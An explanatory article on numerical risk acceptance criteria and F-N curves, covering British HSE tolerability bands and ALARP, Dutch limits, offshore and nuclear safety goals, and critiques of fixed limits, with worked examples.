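# Risk acceptance criteria and F-N curves: numerical limits on tolerable risk, from industrial safety to frontier AI

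## How numerical limits on risk and F-N curves work

Risk acceptance criteria are rules that state when an organisation may run a risk and when it must reduce the risk or stop. Regulators apply them to chemical plants, offshore platforms, nuclear reactors and dams. Some are qualitative, such as the rule that no single failure should lead to an accident, which Haugen and Rausand list in *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Others are risk thresholds, which set a numerical limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For accidents that could kill many people at once, the threshold is often a line on an F-N diagram, a graph that plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. The idea goes back to reactor safety in the 1960s. Researchers and policymakers now disagree about whether something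 comparable can work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Individual and societal risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential of a thing to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that someone will suffer a specified harm from it. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how likely the tank is to leak and what the gas would do to the people nearby. A statement of risk therefore needs both a likelihood and a severity. Engineers estimate both by quantitative risk assessment, which calculates them from equipment failure data, physical models and expert judgement.

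Individual risk is the chance per year that the activity kills one particular exposed person. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook chapter, gives it as the yearly probability of the accident multiplied by the probability that the person dies if the accident happens. Suppose a storage tank has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year, and everyone living within range has a 1 in 10 chance of dying if it does. Each of those residents then has an individual risk of 1 in a million per year.

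That figure does not depend on how many neighbours there are. With 20 people in range, an explosion would kill about 2. If a developer builds an estate and 2,000 people move in, the same explosion would kill about 200, but each resident's individual risk is still one in a million. The societal risk, the chance per year that a single accident kills many people at once, has grown. Lewis, a director of the consultancy Risktec, makes the same contrast in *Risk Criteria* (2007) with two sites that differ only in how many people live around them.

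Many people can also die without any large accident. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. Selling 1,000 of these cars would mean one expected death per century, while selling 10 million would mean 100 per year, though no driver would be in more danger. The expected number of deaths per year counts these deaths, which a limit on mass-casualty accidents would miss because they happen one crash at a time.

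### Three bands and the ALARP test

HSE sorts risks into three bands. It rules out activities in the unacceptable band, whatever their benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the broadly acceptable band resemble those people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask for further action. HSE calls the middle band tolerable. People put up with these risks for the sake of something they want, such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that the operator assesses the risk properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Tolerable is a weaker word than acceptable because, as Haugen and Rausand explain, accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it is, while tolerating it means keeping it under review and continuing to reduce it where possible. The scheme grew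 out of a document on nuclear power stations that HSE published in 1988.

Two thresholds separate the bands. Above the upper one, no benefit can justify the risk. Below it, the operator may reject further safety measures because of their cost, but only after weighing that cost. In the middle band, the operator has to list the possible improvements and adopt each one that is reasonably practicable. Lewis describes it as a common misconception that a risk is ALARP simply because it falls in this band.

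The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. To decline a safety measure, an operator must prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The duty does not require operators to eliminate risk whatever the sacrifice, as the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) explains for the nuclear industry.

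A made-up case shows how much work the word "gross" does. A site has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, and a new valve would halve that chance over a working life of 20 years. The valve prevents 10 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.01 deaths in expectation. HSE's 2001 benchmark for preventing one death was about £1 million, a figure taken from road safety that reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The benefit is then £10,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a valve costing £30,000. Under the gross disproportion test the operator probably has to fit it. Haugen and Rausand report that HSE specifies a multiplication factor of 10 where the risk is close to the upper limit, which would make anything up to £100,000 worth spending. (The sum ignores discounting, and also the damage to the plant that the valve would prevent.)

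British law on this point may be about to change. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a judge who called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025 the government-appointed Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took the same view in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* and recommended legislation under which a measure need only be proportionate to the risk. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the Treasury has said that it is taking forward all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. However, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an outside assessment that found significant progress on only 10 of 47 recommendations, with clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late. HSE was already reviewing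 its ALARP guidelines for inspectors in June 2025, but said then that it did not intend to change the principles of the three-band framework.

### From Farmer's line to the F-N curve

The vertical scale of the bands must be a measure of risk. Individual risk, the risk to one person, is easy to place on that scale because it is a single number. Societal risk is harder to place because a plant can have many possible accidents of different sizes and likelihoods.

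In 1967, in work on where to site nuclear reactors, F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a limit line for accidents of all sizes, with frequency on one axis and consequence on the other. Farmer argued that judging a reactor only by its "maximum credible accident", the worst one that designers thought believable, neglected smaller accidents that were much more probable. Under the proposed limit, an accident with twice the consequence had to be at most about half as frequent. Farmer measured consequence by the amount of radioactive material released, not by deaths. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor meeting Farmer's limit would impose on any one member of the public.

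An F-N curve shows the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and F(N), the total yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people, on the vertical axis. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) draw a basic distinction between limit lines that apply to individual accident sequences and those that apply to cumulative curves like this one.

Take a plant with three possible accidents:

- one that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 4 in a million per year
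- one that kills 50, at 5 in ten million per year
- one that kills 100, at 2 in ten million per year

F(N) is easiest to calculate starting with the deadliest accident. Only one accident kills 100 or more people, so F(100) is 2 in ten million per year. Two kill 50 or more, so F(50) is 5 + 2 = 7 in ten million. All three kill 10 or more. The least deadly has a frequency of 4 in a million, or 40 in ten million, so F(10) is 40 + 5 + 2 = 47 in ten million. This equals 4.7 in a million, or about one accident in 213,000 years.

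The curve is flat between these points. No accident on the list kills between 11 and 49 people, so accidents that kill 30 or more people are as frequent as accidents that kill 50 or more. The curve descends to the right in steps and drops to zero beyond 100 deaths. Analysts draw it on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, because both the frequencies and the death tolls can span several powers of ten.

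Adding up the frequencies prevents an analyst from making a plant look safer by splitting one accident into several. Suppose an analyst splits the 50-death accident into ten variants, one for each of ten wind directions, each with a tenth of the original frequency. Against a limit on separate accidents, each variant looks ten times better than the original, although the plant is no safer. F(50) stays the same because the variants' frequencies add up to the original frequency.

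The curve also gives the expected number of deaths per year. Multiplying each accident's death toll by its frequency and adding the results gives 0.00004 + 0.000025 + 0.00002, or 0.000085 deaths a year. Adding up F(N) for every N from 1 to 100 gives the same answer, so on ordinary axes the expected deaths are the area under the staircase. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, note that analysts often use this expectation to measure the potential impact of a source of risk. Lewis, who calls it potential loss of life, finds it convenient for comparing designs of the same facility but knows of no organisation that sets a limit on it. Expected deaths don't show how many people a single accident could kill. A plant whose only possible accident kills one person, with a frequency of 85 in a million per year, has the same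 expected deaths as the plant with three accidents, even though the second plant could kill 100 people at once.

### The criterion line and its slope

To turn the curve into a test, a regulator draws a criterion line that the curve of a tolerable activity must not cross. The usual formula is

F(N) = C/Nᵃ

where C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and a sets how fast the allowance shrinks as the death toll rises. On logarithmic axes the formula gives a straight line, and a is its downward slope. With a = 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. With a = 2 it must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls the first "risk neutral" and the second "risk averse", and explains the steeper slope by public aversion to disasters: people may regard 1,000 deaths in one explosion as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate road accidents.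 A regulator can also draw a second, lower line, and the two then divide the diagram into the same three bands as before.

Two points on the line determine both constants. In an example from Lewis, a company decides it could not survive accidents that kill 10 or more people more often than once in 10 years, or 100 or more people more often than once in 300 years. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must therefore be thirty times rarer, which gives a slope of about 1.5. If the company runs 30 sites and divides the allowance equally, each site's line is thirty times lower. A value of C therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers a site, a company or a whole industry.

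The table compares the three-accident plant with two lines, 0.01/N (British practice) and 0.001/N² (Dutch practice). (10⁻⁶ is one in a million.) It is enough to check the three accident sizes, because the curve is flat between them while the line keeps falling, so the margin is smallest at the right-hand end of each step.

| Deaths (N) | Plant's F(N), per year | Limit 0.01/N | Limit 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
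| 10 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻³ (met) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ (met) |
| 50 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (met) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (exceeded) |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ (met) | 1 × 10⁻⁷ (exceeded) |

The plant meets the 0.01/N limit, with frequencies more than 200 times below it at every point. It meets the 0.001/N² limit at 10 deaths but exceeds it by 75% at 50 deaths and reaches twice the limit at 100. It fails because of the steeper slope. With C still at 0.001 but a slope of 1, the limit at 100 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant would be fifty times below it. The plant would also pass a check on individual risk, because if 1,000 neighbours share the danger equally, each has less than a one in ten million chance of dying from it per year.

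The choice of line therefore determines whether this plant may run, and it can require far more than the ALARP test would. Some critics have called this choice inconsistent. The plant could get under the steeper line by cutting the frequency of the 100-death accident to 1 in ten million per year and that of the 50-death accident to 3 in ten million per year. Over 20 years, this would prevent an expected 0.0004 deaths. At £1 million per death, even with the factor of 10, the ALARP test would require spending only about £4,000. A regulator who treats the steeper line as a fixed limit would insist on the reduction whatever it costs, or close the plant.

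## The case for fixed limits, and the numbers regulators chose

Regulators defend limits that apply regardless of cost mainly on grounds of fairness. Under HSE's equity-based criterion, everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so no activity may expose anyone to more than a set level of risk, however large its benefits.

Cost-benefit analysis alone sets no maximum on the risk to an individual. Suppose a plant earns £100 million a year and gives each of its ten nearest neighbours a 1 in 100 chance of dying in any year. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, valued at £100,000 using HSE's benchmark of £1 million per death. If no safety measure costs less than it saves, the plant passes a cost-benefit test, although a neighbour who stayed for 50 years would have about a 40% chance of dying from it. The neighbours may also receive little of the £100 million. HSE's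 *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while people much further away share the benefits.

HSE combines equity with other approaches. It concedes that a regime built only on limits tends to push assessors towards worst-case assumptions, which overstate the risk and can lead to disproportionate precautions. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as factories that produce medicines. In the three-band scheme, equity governs the top band, cost-benefit reasoning dominates the other two, and good technical practice applies throughout.

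The other main argument is that a limit published in advance opens the decision to people outside the regulator. HSE wrote its 1988 document because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, found that the public had too little information to understand how Britain regulated nuclear safety. Many experts thought the figures were too uncertain for the public to grasp, or that discussing them would only provoke objections. HSE thought the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable, and that they need the best available technical advice to do so. It also hoped that publishing its criteria would make regulators' decisions more consistent, though it did not intend every industry to have the same number.

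Dutch experience gives this argument some support. In 1975 the Netherlands debated whether to let liquefied natural gas tankers into Rotterdam harbour, and some people predicted explosions with the power of an atomic bomb. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* reports that the wish to quantify such fears drove early Dutch research on risk, and that defining risk by both probability and effect made the debate more realistic. This is stronger evidence for estimating risks in numbers than for turning any particular number into a limit.

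### Britain's limits for individuals

HSE uses three figures for individual risk, all of which it first justified in the nuclear document.

| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | How HSE arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | The most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | Ten times below the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
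| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable band | About the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave |

The equity argument explains why there should be a limit but doesn't determine where it should be, so HSE based the workers' limit on the risks people already tolerated. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced a risk above 1 in 1,000.

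Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general, but in its 1992 revision it adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear power stations, partly because a new station could achieve it.

In 2001 HSE described its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". It explained that it had derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and that most industries do much better. It added that activities dangerous enough to approach the limits also tend to alarm the public, and that this alarm often determines whether the risk is accepted before the limits are applied. In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry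 and related work, so even the higher rate was a thirteenth of the limit for workers. However, averages across an industry can hide small groups in much more danger, who are the people an individual limit is meant to protect.

Public concern can also lead to regulation that the level of risk alone would not justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low.

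The ALARP test usually requires far more of operators than the upper limit does, so the limit rarely constrains them, but it can still matter as a backstop. If Parliament replaces gross disproportion with the plain proportionality test that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended, operators will be able to reject more safety measures in the tolerable band, and the upper limit will constrain them more often.

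### Canvey Island and the 50-death criterion

HSE based its criterion for accidents that kill many people on the case of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations is close to where people live. HSE carried out a large study of what a major accident there could do. After the operators made improvements and Parliament discussed the reports, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE generalised from that judgement, and regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. Drawing a line through this point with a slope of 1 gives the British line of 0.01/N.

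HSE's publications give different figures for what ministers had tolerated. The 2001 document puts the Canvey point at 50 deaths, with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The HSE nuclear document, as revised in 1992, gives the same frequency for more than 1,500 casualties in its main text and for 500 deaths in an appendix. Those two figures could be compatible, because casualties may include the injured, but 50 deaths and 500 deaths are different limits. A line with a slope of 1 through the 500-death point would allow an accident that kills 50 or more people once in 500 years, ten times as often as the 2001 criterion does.

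HSE says F-N criteria have drawbacks but have proved helpful "in the absence of much else". It applies the Canvey criterion directly only to major industrial installations, and the criterion may not suit other risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

*Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reported HSE estimates that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites, or about one in 28, exceeded the societal criterion. Sites therefore exceed it much more often than they exceed the individual limits. However, O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, called the 50-death figure "indicative" and wrote that there were as yet no widely agreed societal risk criteria. HSE consulted the public in 2007 and then tested methods around seven sites, aiming to use societal risk in planning decisions.

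The trials addressed a gap in HSE's advice on new housing estates, which took account of how many people would live in an estate but not how many already lived near the plant. A series of estates could each pass while the number of people within reach of one accident kept growing. The estimates are also cautious, because HSE must assume that a site holds all the hazardous material its planning consent allows. A site's estimated risk can therefore exceed the criterion even when it holds much less.

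### The Dutch limits

The Netherlands has a stricter limit for individuals, which has had legal force since 2004. As Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (2010), authorities calculate the risk to an unprotected person who is always present at a given spot and draw a contour where that risk equals one in a million per year. They refuse permits for building projects or plant changes that would leave homes or other vulnerable buildings inside the contour.

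This is 100 times stricter than Britain's 1 in 10,000, but the two figures serve different purposes. The closer British equivalent is HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants. In its 2001 document, HSE advises against most significant housing developments where the risk is above 10 in a million, raises no objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. HSE can be stricter here because refusing permission for an unbuilt estate costs relatively little, whereas making an existing plant safer can be expensive. Cost therefore influences where HSE sets its limits, even though the right to protection is unconditional under the equity argument.

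Nobody seems sure where the figure of one in a million came from. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* collects several explanations. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the figure was largely symbolic. Others traced it to the idea that industry should be no more dangerous than natural hazards such as floods and lightning. In the United States, the Food Safety Council used one in a million for exposure over a lifetime, which is about 70 times stricter than the same figure applied per year.

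Dutch engineers of the 1970s also suggested much lower numbers. Buschmann multiplied the accepted 1 in 10,000 chance of a coastal flood by a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in one, and proposed the result, 1 in 10 million per year, as a negligible risk. Van Trier proposed 1 in a billion for risks that people do not choose. The final figure falls within a wide range of proposals, each based on some reasoning.

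The societal value of 0.001/N² began as a criterion for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. The government later extended it to all sites under the Seveso Directive, the European law on major industrial accidents. Jonkman and colleagues point out that similar criteria therefore apply to very different installations, although reducing the risk costs much more at some than at others.

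At 50 deaths, the Dutch value is 500 times lower than the British criterion, and its steeper slope widens the gap to a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths. Their legal roles also differ. HSE's criterion marks the edge of the intolerable band. The Dutch government downgraded its societal risk value to an "orientation value", which authorities could exceed if they justified the decision.

HSE's project on societal risk found little sign that the public objects to large death tolls as such, although that aversion is meant to justify the steeper slope. According to O'Donnell, people seem to react more to the type of accident, whether a company or the government is to blame, and what the accident suggests about future dangers. On balance, opinion in the project was against building an aversion to large accidents into the numbers.

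In parts of the Netherlands, the estimated flood risk is far above the limit set for industry. Jonkman and colleagues fitted lines of the form C/N² to the estimated risk in areas behind the dikes. In the two worst areas, C was above 100, more than 100,000 times the industrial value of 0.001. One reason to treat the hazards differently is that a dike reduces a natural danger, while a chemical plant creates a new one. Even so, the fixed value had brought consistency only within industrial policy.

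The Netherlands stopped prescribing the F-N calculation on 1 January 2024, when the Omgevingswet, a new law on planning and the environment, took effect. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the fire service, described the changes in advance. Authorities still apply the individual limit, but for large accidents they now start from "attention areas", zones around a plant where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. A fire zone, for example, extends to the distance at which heat radiation falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre.

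These zones depend on how far the effects of an accident reach, and no line sets a maximum frequency for each death toll. Authorities must still consider the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people, and they may calculate the societal risk or ask the applicant to do it. The country with the steeper line has thus kept its fixed limit for individual risk but made the F-N curve optional.

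### Offshore platforms

An offshore platform has no neighbours, but its workers live next to the hazard and cannot easily leave. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators calculate the risk of losing the "temporary safe refuge", the part of a platform that protects people from a major fire or explosion. Cullen wanted operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria, subject to HSE's scrutiny, but asked HSE to propose the first one for the refuge. HSE suggested that the chance of a breach should be below 1 in 1,000 per year.

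This threshold applies to the failure of a safety function, so the assessor does not have to predict how many people would die. To compare it with other criteria, HSE assumed that a breach would kill everyone on a platform with 100 people aboard. On that assumption, the threshold lies exactly on the line through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 and is ten times higher than the later 0.01/N line. A worker who spent half the year aboard would have a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk of death from this cause alone, half the maximum for workers. HSE warned against reading much into the comparison, because it had proposed the figure for one particular purpose.

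### Nuclear reactors

A limit on reactor accidents can cover one plant or a country's whole fleet. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across an entire programme of modern British reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had chosen instead to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time.

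In the United States, by contrast, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but left the term undefined, and for decades regulators licensed reactors without saying how much risk remained. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives better. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a first set of numerical goals in 1980. The committee accepted that risk estimates were uncertain and that engineers would often have to rely on judgement, but thought the goals would give them a standard to measure against.

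The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986. It has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within 1 mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

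If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first objective is 1 in 2 million. If cancer kills 1 in 500, the second is 1 in 500,000. A trial version from 1983 averaged the cancer risk over 50 miles. The smaller circle makes the test stricter because it leaves out distant people whose low doses would reduce the average.

Neither objective limits how many people one accident may kill, because both concern individual risk, as the advisory committee pointed out about the cancer objective in 1985. The committee's 1980 proposal included separate limits on societal risk, with extra weight for accidents that cause many early deaths, but the NRC did not adopt them. The objectives also leave out contaminated land. NRC staff raised this in 2000 and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update the agency's cost-benefit guidance instead of exploring a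 new policy.

In daily work the NRC relies on two simpler measures. It looks for a frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a frequency of large early releases of radioactivity below 1 in 100,000. "Early" means before people nearby have had time to evacuate. Using existing risk assessments, NRC staff chose the second figure to ensure that a plant would meet the objective for prompt deaths.

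The NRC treats the numbers in its 1986 policy as goals rather than strict limits. It uses them to judge whether its regulations are adequate, and to screen proposals that would make existing plants add safety features. The policy does not replace the NRC's ordinary regulations, and a plant does not lose its licence solely for missing a goal. The commissioners rejected a revised version in 2001, and the policy remains unchanged.

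Its place in the licensing of new reactors is less clear. In 2020 the commissioners told their staff that the established policy on safety goals gave an acceptable minimum standard for new designs. On 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that can accommodate designs other than conventional water-cooled reactors. Part 53 requires an appropriate level of safety based on comprehensive risk metrics, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that applicants propose those metrics and the performance objectives themselves. If so, an applicant could propose the 1986 percentages or argue for something else. This suits unfamiliar designs, but it gives up one advantage regulators see in a fixed limit, that everyone knows the number before the application arrives.

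## The case against fixed limits, and the replies

### Judging a curve by its worst point

An F-N curve fails if it crosses the criterion line anywhere, so the result depends only on the curve's worst point, where the ratio of F(N) to the limit at N is highest. A ratio of 1 at that point means that the curve just touches the line, and anything higher is intolerable. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that judging a system by this one point makes F-N criteria unreasonable and inconsistent.

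An example with the line 1/N shows why this can be unreasonable. That line is far too lenient for real use, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. A system whose only accident kills 100 people, with a frequency of 0.01 a year, just touches the line and causes 1 expected death a year. A second system has accidents of every size up to 100 deaths, and its curve follows the line all the way. It causes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, expected deaths a year. Both systems score exactly 1, although the second kills about five times as many people on average. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of workshop slides by Høj, gives a 7.5-fold gap for accidents of up to 1,000 deaths.

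The gap remains when the line is 1/N² and harm is the square of the death toll, a measure that a regulator who especially dislikes large accidents might prefer to expected deaths. The single 100-death accident that touches this line causes 1 unit of expected harm a year, while a curve that follows the line up to 100 deaths causes about 8.7.

The charge of inconsistency comes from combining systems. If two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable when the regulator adds up their allowances. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a counterexample. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Each system just touches the line 1/N, so the allowance for the pair is 2/N. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people, against a limit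 of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. At 100 deaths the ratio is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. The pair's score is the higher ratio, 0.55, so it seems to have almost half its allowance to spare, though neither system has become safer. If the regulator treated the pair as a single system under the original line, it would score 1.1 and fail.

This matters in practice because someone has to decide what counts as one system. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, gives the example of the Dutch limit for transporting hazardous materials, which applied to each kilometre of a route. A 25-kilometre route passes if every kilometre just meets the limit. A second route of the same length fails if one kilometre carries five times the permitted risk and the other 24 carry very little, although its total risk is only about a fifth of the first route's. Companies could also exploit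 the choice of unit by splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities, each with its own allowance. Dutch rules once discouraged this by applying the individual risk limit between neighbouring plants, but the government dropped that provision in 2004.

The best reply is that regulators can use societal lines as guidelines, as HSE does and as Dutch authorities did with their orientation value. If crossing the line only prompts a closer look, officials can examine the whole curve and correct an unreasonable result. This works less well for a system that stays just under the line at every point, because it may never get the closer look. Guidelines also weaken the argument from fairness, because people can't rely on a limit that officials may set aside.

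### Expected disutility as the alternative

Evans and Verlander propose that decision-makers instead minimise expected disutility, meaning average harm. The analyst gives each accident a harm score, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, the total is the expected number of deaths. A decision-maker who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can use a score that rises faster than the death toll. The total for several systems combined is always the sum of their separate totals, so the inconsistency disappears.

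Jongejan shows why a fixed line can't reproduce such preferences. A plant might have a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Suppose a decision-maker finds this just acceptable and draws a criterion line that fits tightly around the plant's curve. If the operator then eliminated the larger accident, the smaller one could happen 10% more often without making the plant worse than before if harm is the number of deaths, or twice as often if harm is the square of the death toll. The line allows an increase of only 1%, because it limits the combined frequency of both accidents. It would match the decision-maker's preferences only if killing 100 people were no worse than killing 10.

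The method also shows what a steep line implies about the value of lives. Høj starts from 7 million Swiss francs per death and treats the slope of the line as the exponent on the death toll in the harm score. With a slope of 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs, a thousand times the total for 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. With a slope of 3, the loss is 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times the yearly output of the world economy. Høj recommends estimating the indirect harm of large accidents directly instead of leaving it implicit in the slope.

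Choosing the harm score is still a value judgement, and people may disagree about it as much as about a criterion line. The score may also need to include more than an accident's death toll, since people may judge an accident that kills ten people differently depending on how many smaller accidents happened that year.

Minimising average harm also gives up any guarantee about the worst accidents. Suppose a new technology would prevent two ordinary deaths a year but bring a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, which is 1 expected death a year. If harm is measured in deaths, the technology reduces average harm. The British line would rule it out, because 0.01/N allows an accident of that size only once in a million years. Some people would count this as a reason to keep the line. Jongejan doubts that anyone can derive F-N limits from expected utility theory, but still thinks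 they can be practical tools for roughly balancing large accidents against other interests.

### Costs, benefits and fairness

A limit on risk doesn't account for what the risky activity is worth or what it would cost to make it safer. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) argues that nobody can judge risks separately from benefits, and that money spent on reducing one risk can't be spent on other needs, including reducing other risks. The council didn't reject limits altogether, and thought that for routine problems the government could choose between strict standards, self-regulation, and weighing risk reduction against its cost.

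Jongejan's version of this objection applies only to societal limits. An individual limit is about fairness, which is a good reason to make it the same everywhere. A societal limit is meant to balance the harm of large accidents against the cost of preventing them, which is a question of efficiency. Because that cost varies from place to place, Jongejan argues that the limit should vary too, and that pressing for uniform societal limits confuses fairness with efficiency.

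Suppose one plant can prevent an expected death for £1 million and another only for £50 million. If a uniform limit makes each plant prevent one death, the total cost is £51 million. If the first plant can prevent a second death for another £1 million, preventing two deaths there would cost £2 million.

Jongejan would ideally set a national limit and divide it between sites or routes according to the cost of reducing risk at each. Because those costs are hard to estimate, Jongejan suggests dividing the limit in proportion to the amount of hazardous material instead. In a hypothetical road network with a national limit of 1.5/N², a route with 36% of the traffic, weighted by hazard, gets a limit of 0.54/N². Jongejan admits that this method lacks scientific rigour and hopes mainly to start a debate.

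The argument depends on an ethic based only on outcomes, as Jongejan also says. Someone could hold that a town, like a person, has a claim not to face destruction for the benefit of people elsewhere. On that view, a societal limit is partly a matter of fairness, which strengthens the case for making it uniform.

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, makes a similar criticism of the cut-offs below which American agencies often ignore a risk or examine it less closely. For example, rules on cleaning up abandoned waste sites require no action if the extra lifetime risk of cancer for a heavily exposed person is below one in a million. Such cut-offs don't account for how many people share the risk. A pollutant that gives 100 million people a lifetime risk of one in two million would fall below the cut-off despite causing 50 expected deaths, while one that gives 100 people a risk of two in a million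 would exceed it with only 0.0002 expected deaths.

Adler considers a range of moral theories and concludes that fully rational officials who followed the rules perfectly would have little reason to use cut-offs. A cut-off may be a sensible shortcut for real officials, who have limited time and attention, but nobody has worked out how to tell which shortcuts are accurate enough to justify the effort they save. Adler also doubts the defence that a clear rule is easier to enforce than a vague one, because checking whether an agency has applied the cut-off correctly can require a risk assessment that is itself open to dispute.

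HSE's three-band scheme applies cost-benefit analysis below a hard ceiling, which answers much of the case against fixed limits. This approach is compatible with Jongejan's argument as long as the ceiling is on individual risk. A hard ceiling on societal risk is still open to the objection about uniformity. In *Introduction to Acceptance Criteria*, Köhler and Høj likewise treat accepting a risk as a choice among alternatives with different costs and benefits, but they leave open whether upper limits are also needed.

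Cost-benefit analysis can also be inconsistent. Jongejan compared five Dutch studies of health and safety measures and found that they measured harm differently, some in deaths and others in years of healthy life lost. Most used a discount rate of 4% a year, but one used 7% as its main rate. Preventing a death 30 years from now counts for 31% as much as preventing one today at a 4% rate, but only 13% as much at 7%. A government that replaced its limits with cost-benefit analysis would have to standardise these choices, or it would again treat similar risks differently.

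### When the limit becomes a target

A limit may also lead operators to do just enough to meet it. The example plant with three possible accidents has frequencies more than 200 times lower than the British line allows, so the line alone gives its owner no reason to fit another valve, however cheap. The problem is worse if the owner chose the limit.

Norway's offshore industry also applied the ALARP principle, but limits played a more active part in its risk assessments than in Britain's. *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry* (Aven and Vinnem, 2005) reports that Norwegian operators had used upper limits for more than 20 years, and that people in the industry commonly thought a risk analysis was meaningless without them. Aven and Vinnem propose dropping predefined limits and choosing measures by their cost-effectiveness in a broad sense. Their proposal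 resembles the British ALARP principle, but they would also change how ALARP is usually applied.

The reply is that an operator below the limit still has to pass the ALARP test. The objection is therefore strongest where the limit is used alone, or where the regulator enforces it more firmly than the ALARP duty. Dropping the limit would also leave no maximum on the risk to a worker on a platform where every improvement was expensive.

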